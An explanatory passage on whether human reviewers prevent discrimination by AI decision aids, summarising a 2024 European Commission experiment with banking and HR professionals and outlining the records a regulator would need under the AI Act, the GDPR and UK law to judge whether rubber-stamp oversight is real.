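In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a work test, and decided how much to repay from money that someone had lent them.

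The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw advice from a fair model, and a third saw advice from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

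Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI showed no preference for women but were still biased over nationality. Those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning did not make them noticeably more sceptical of the generic AI.

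The reviewers didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An inspector who counted only reversals would have thought these reviewers very independent, yet the AI still pushed their choices towards discrimination.

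The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't measure how much the professionals reduced the AI's bias. They followed the AI so loosely that they may have softened its preference for men. The choices were also artificial, with only a few euros at stake, but the professionals' reasoning in follow-up interviews is relevant to real offices. The 13 volunteers put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations monitor outcomes continuously and show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

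### What a regulator would need to see

The table applies each rule to a reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes.

| Rule | Does approving everything break it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not necessarily, if the system made real oversight possible | Tests of whether people can oversee the system as designed |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, if the reviewer never verified the match | Separate records of what each checker examined |
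| GDPR, Article 22 | It may make the decisions solely automated, which needs an exception | How outcomes vary with the machine's score |
| UK general rule | It makes the decisions solely automated if she didn't consider them, which usually requires safeguards | What she examined in each case |
| UK intelligence services | No, if she had an opportunity to reject | Proof that the opportunity existed |

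A record that a reviewer ticked "I have considered this case" would be nearly worthless. A more useful file would contain the machine's output, the documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them, her decision and any reasons. The organisation should break down its results by the machine's recommendation, or the overall average will hide the 700 unread rejections. In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

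These records can show that a reviewer did too little, but not that she did enough. To establish that, a regulator would need to know whether she caught planted errors, what a second review of randomly selected approvals found, and how appeals were decided.

It could also test directly how much a score influences reviewers. Suppose a bank shows each of 200 old loan applications to two reviewers, one of whom sees a low score and the other an average one. If the reviewers refuse 90% of the applications with the low score and 40% with the average one, the bank could no longer claim that its staff barely used the score. Some influence is reasonable, because an accurate score contains useful information, and a court would still have to decide how much is too much.

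The file should also include the reviewer's caseload, her targets, and any warnings she gave about them. Without these, a log of four-second approvals makes her look careless. If her employer required 900 decisions an hour, the same log is evidence against the employer.
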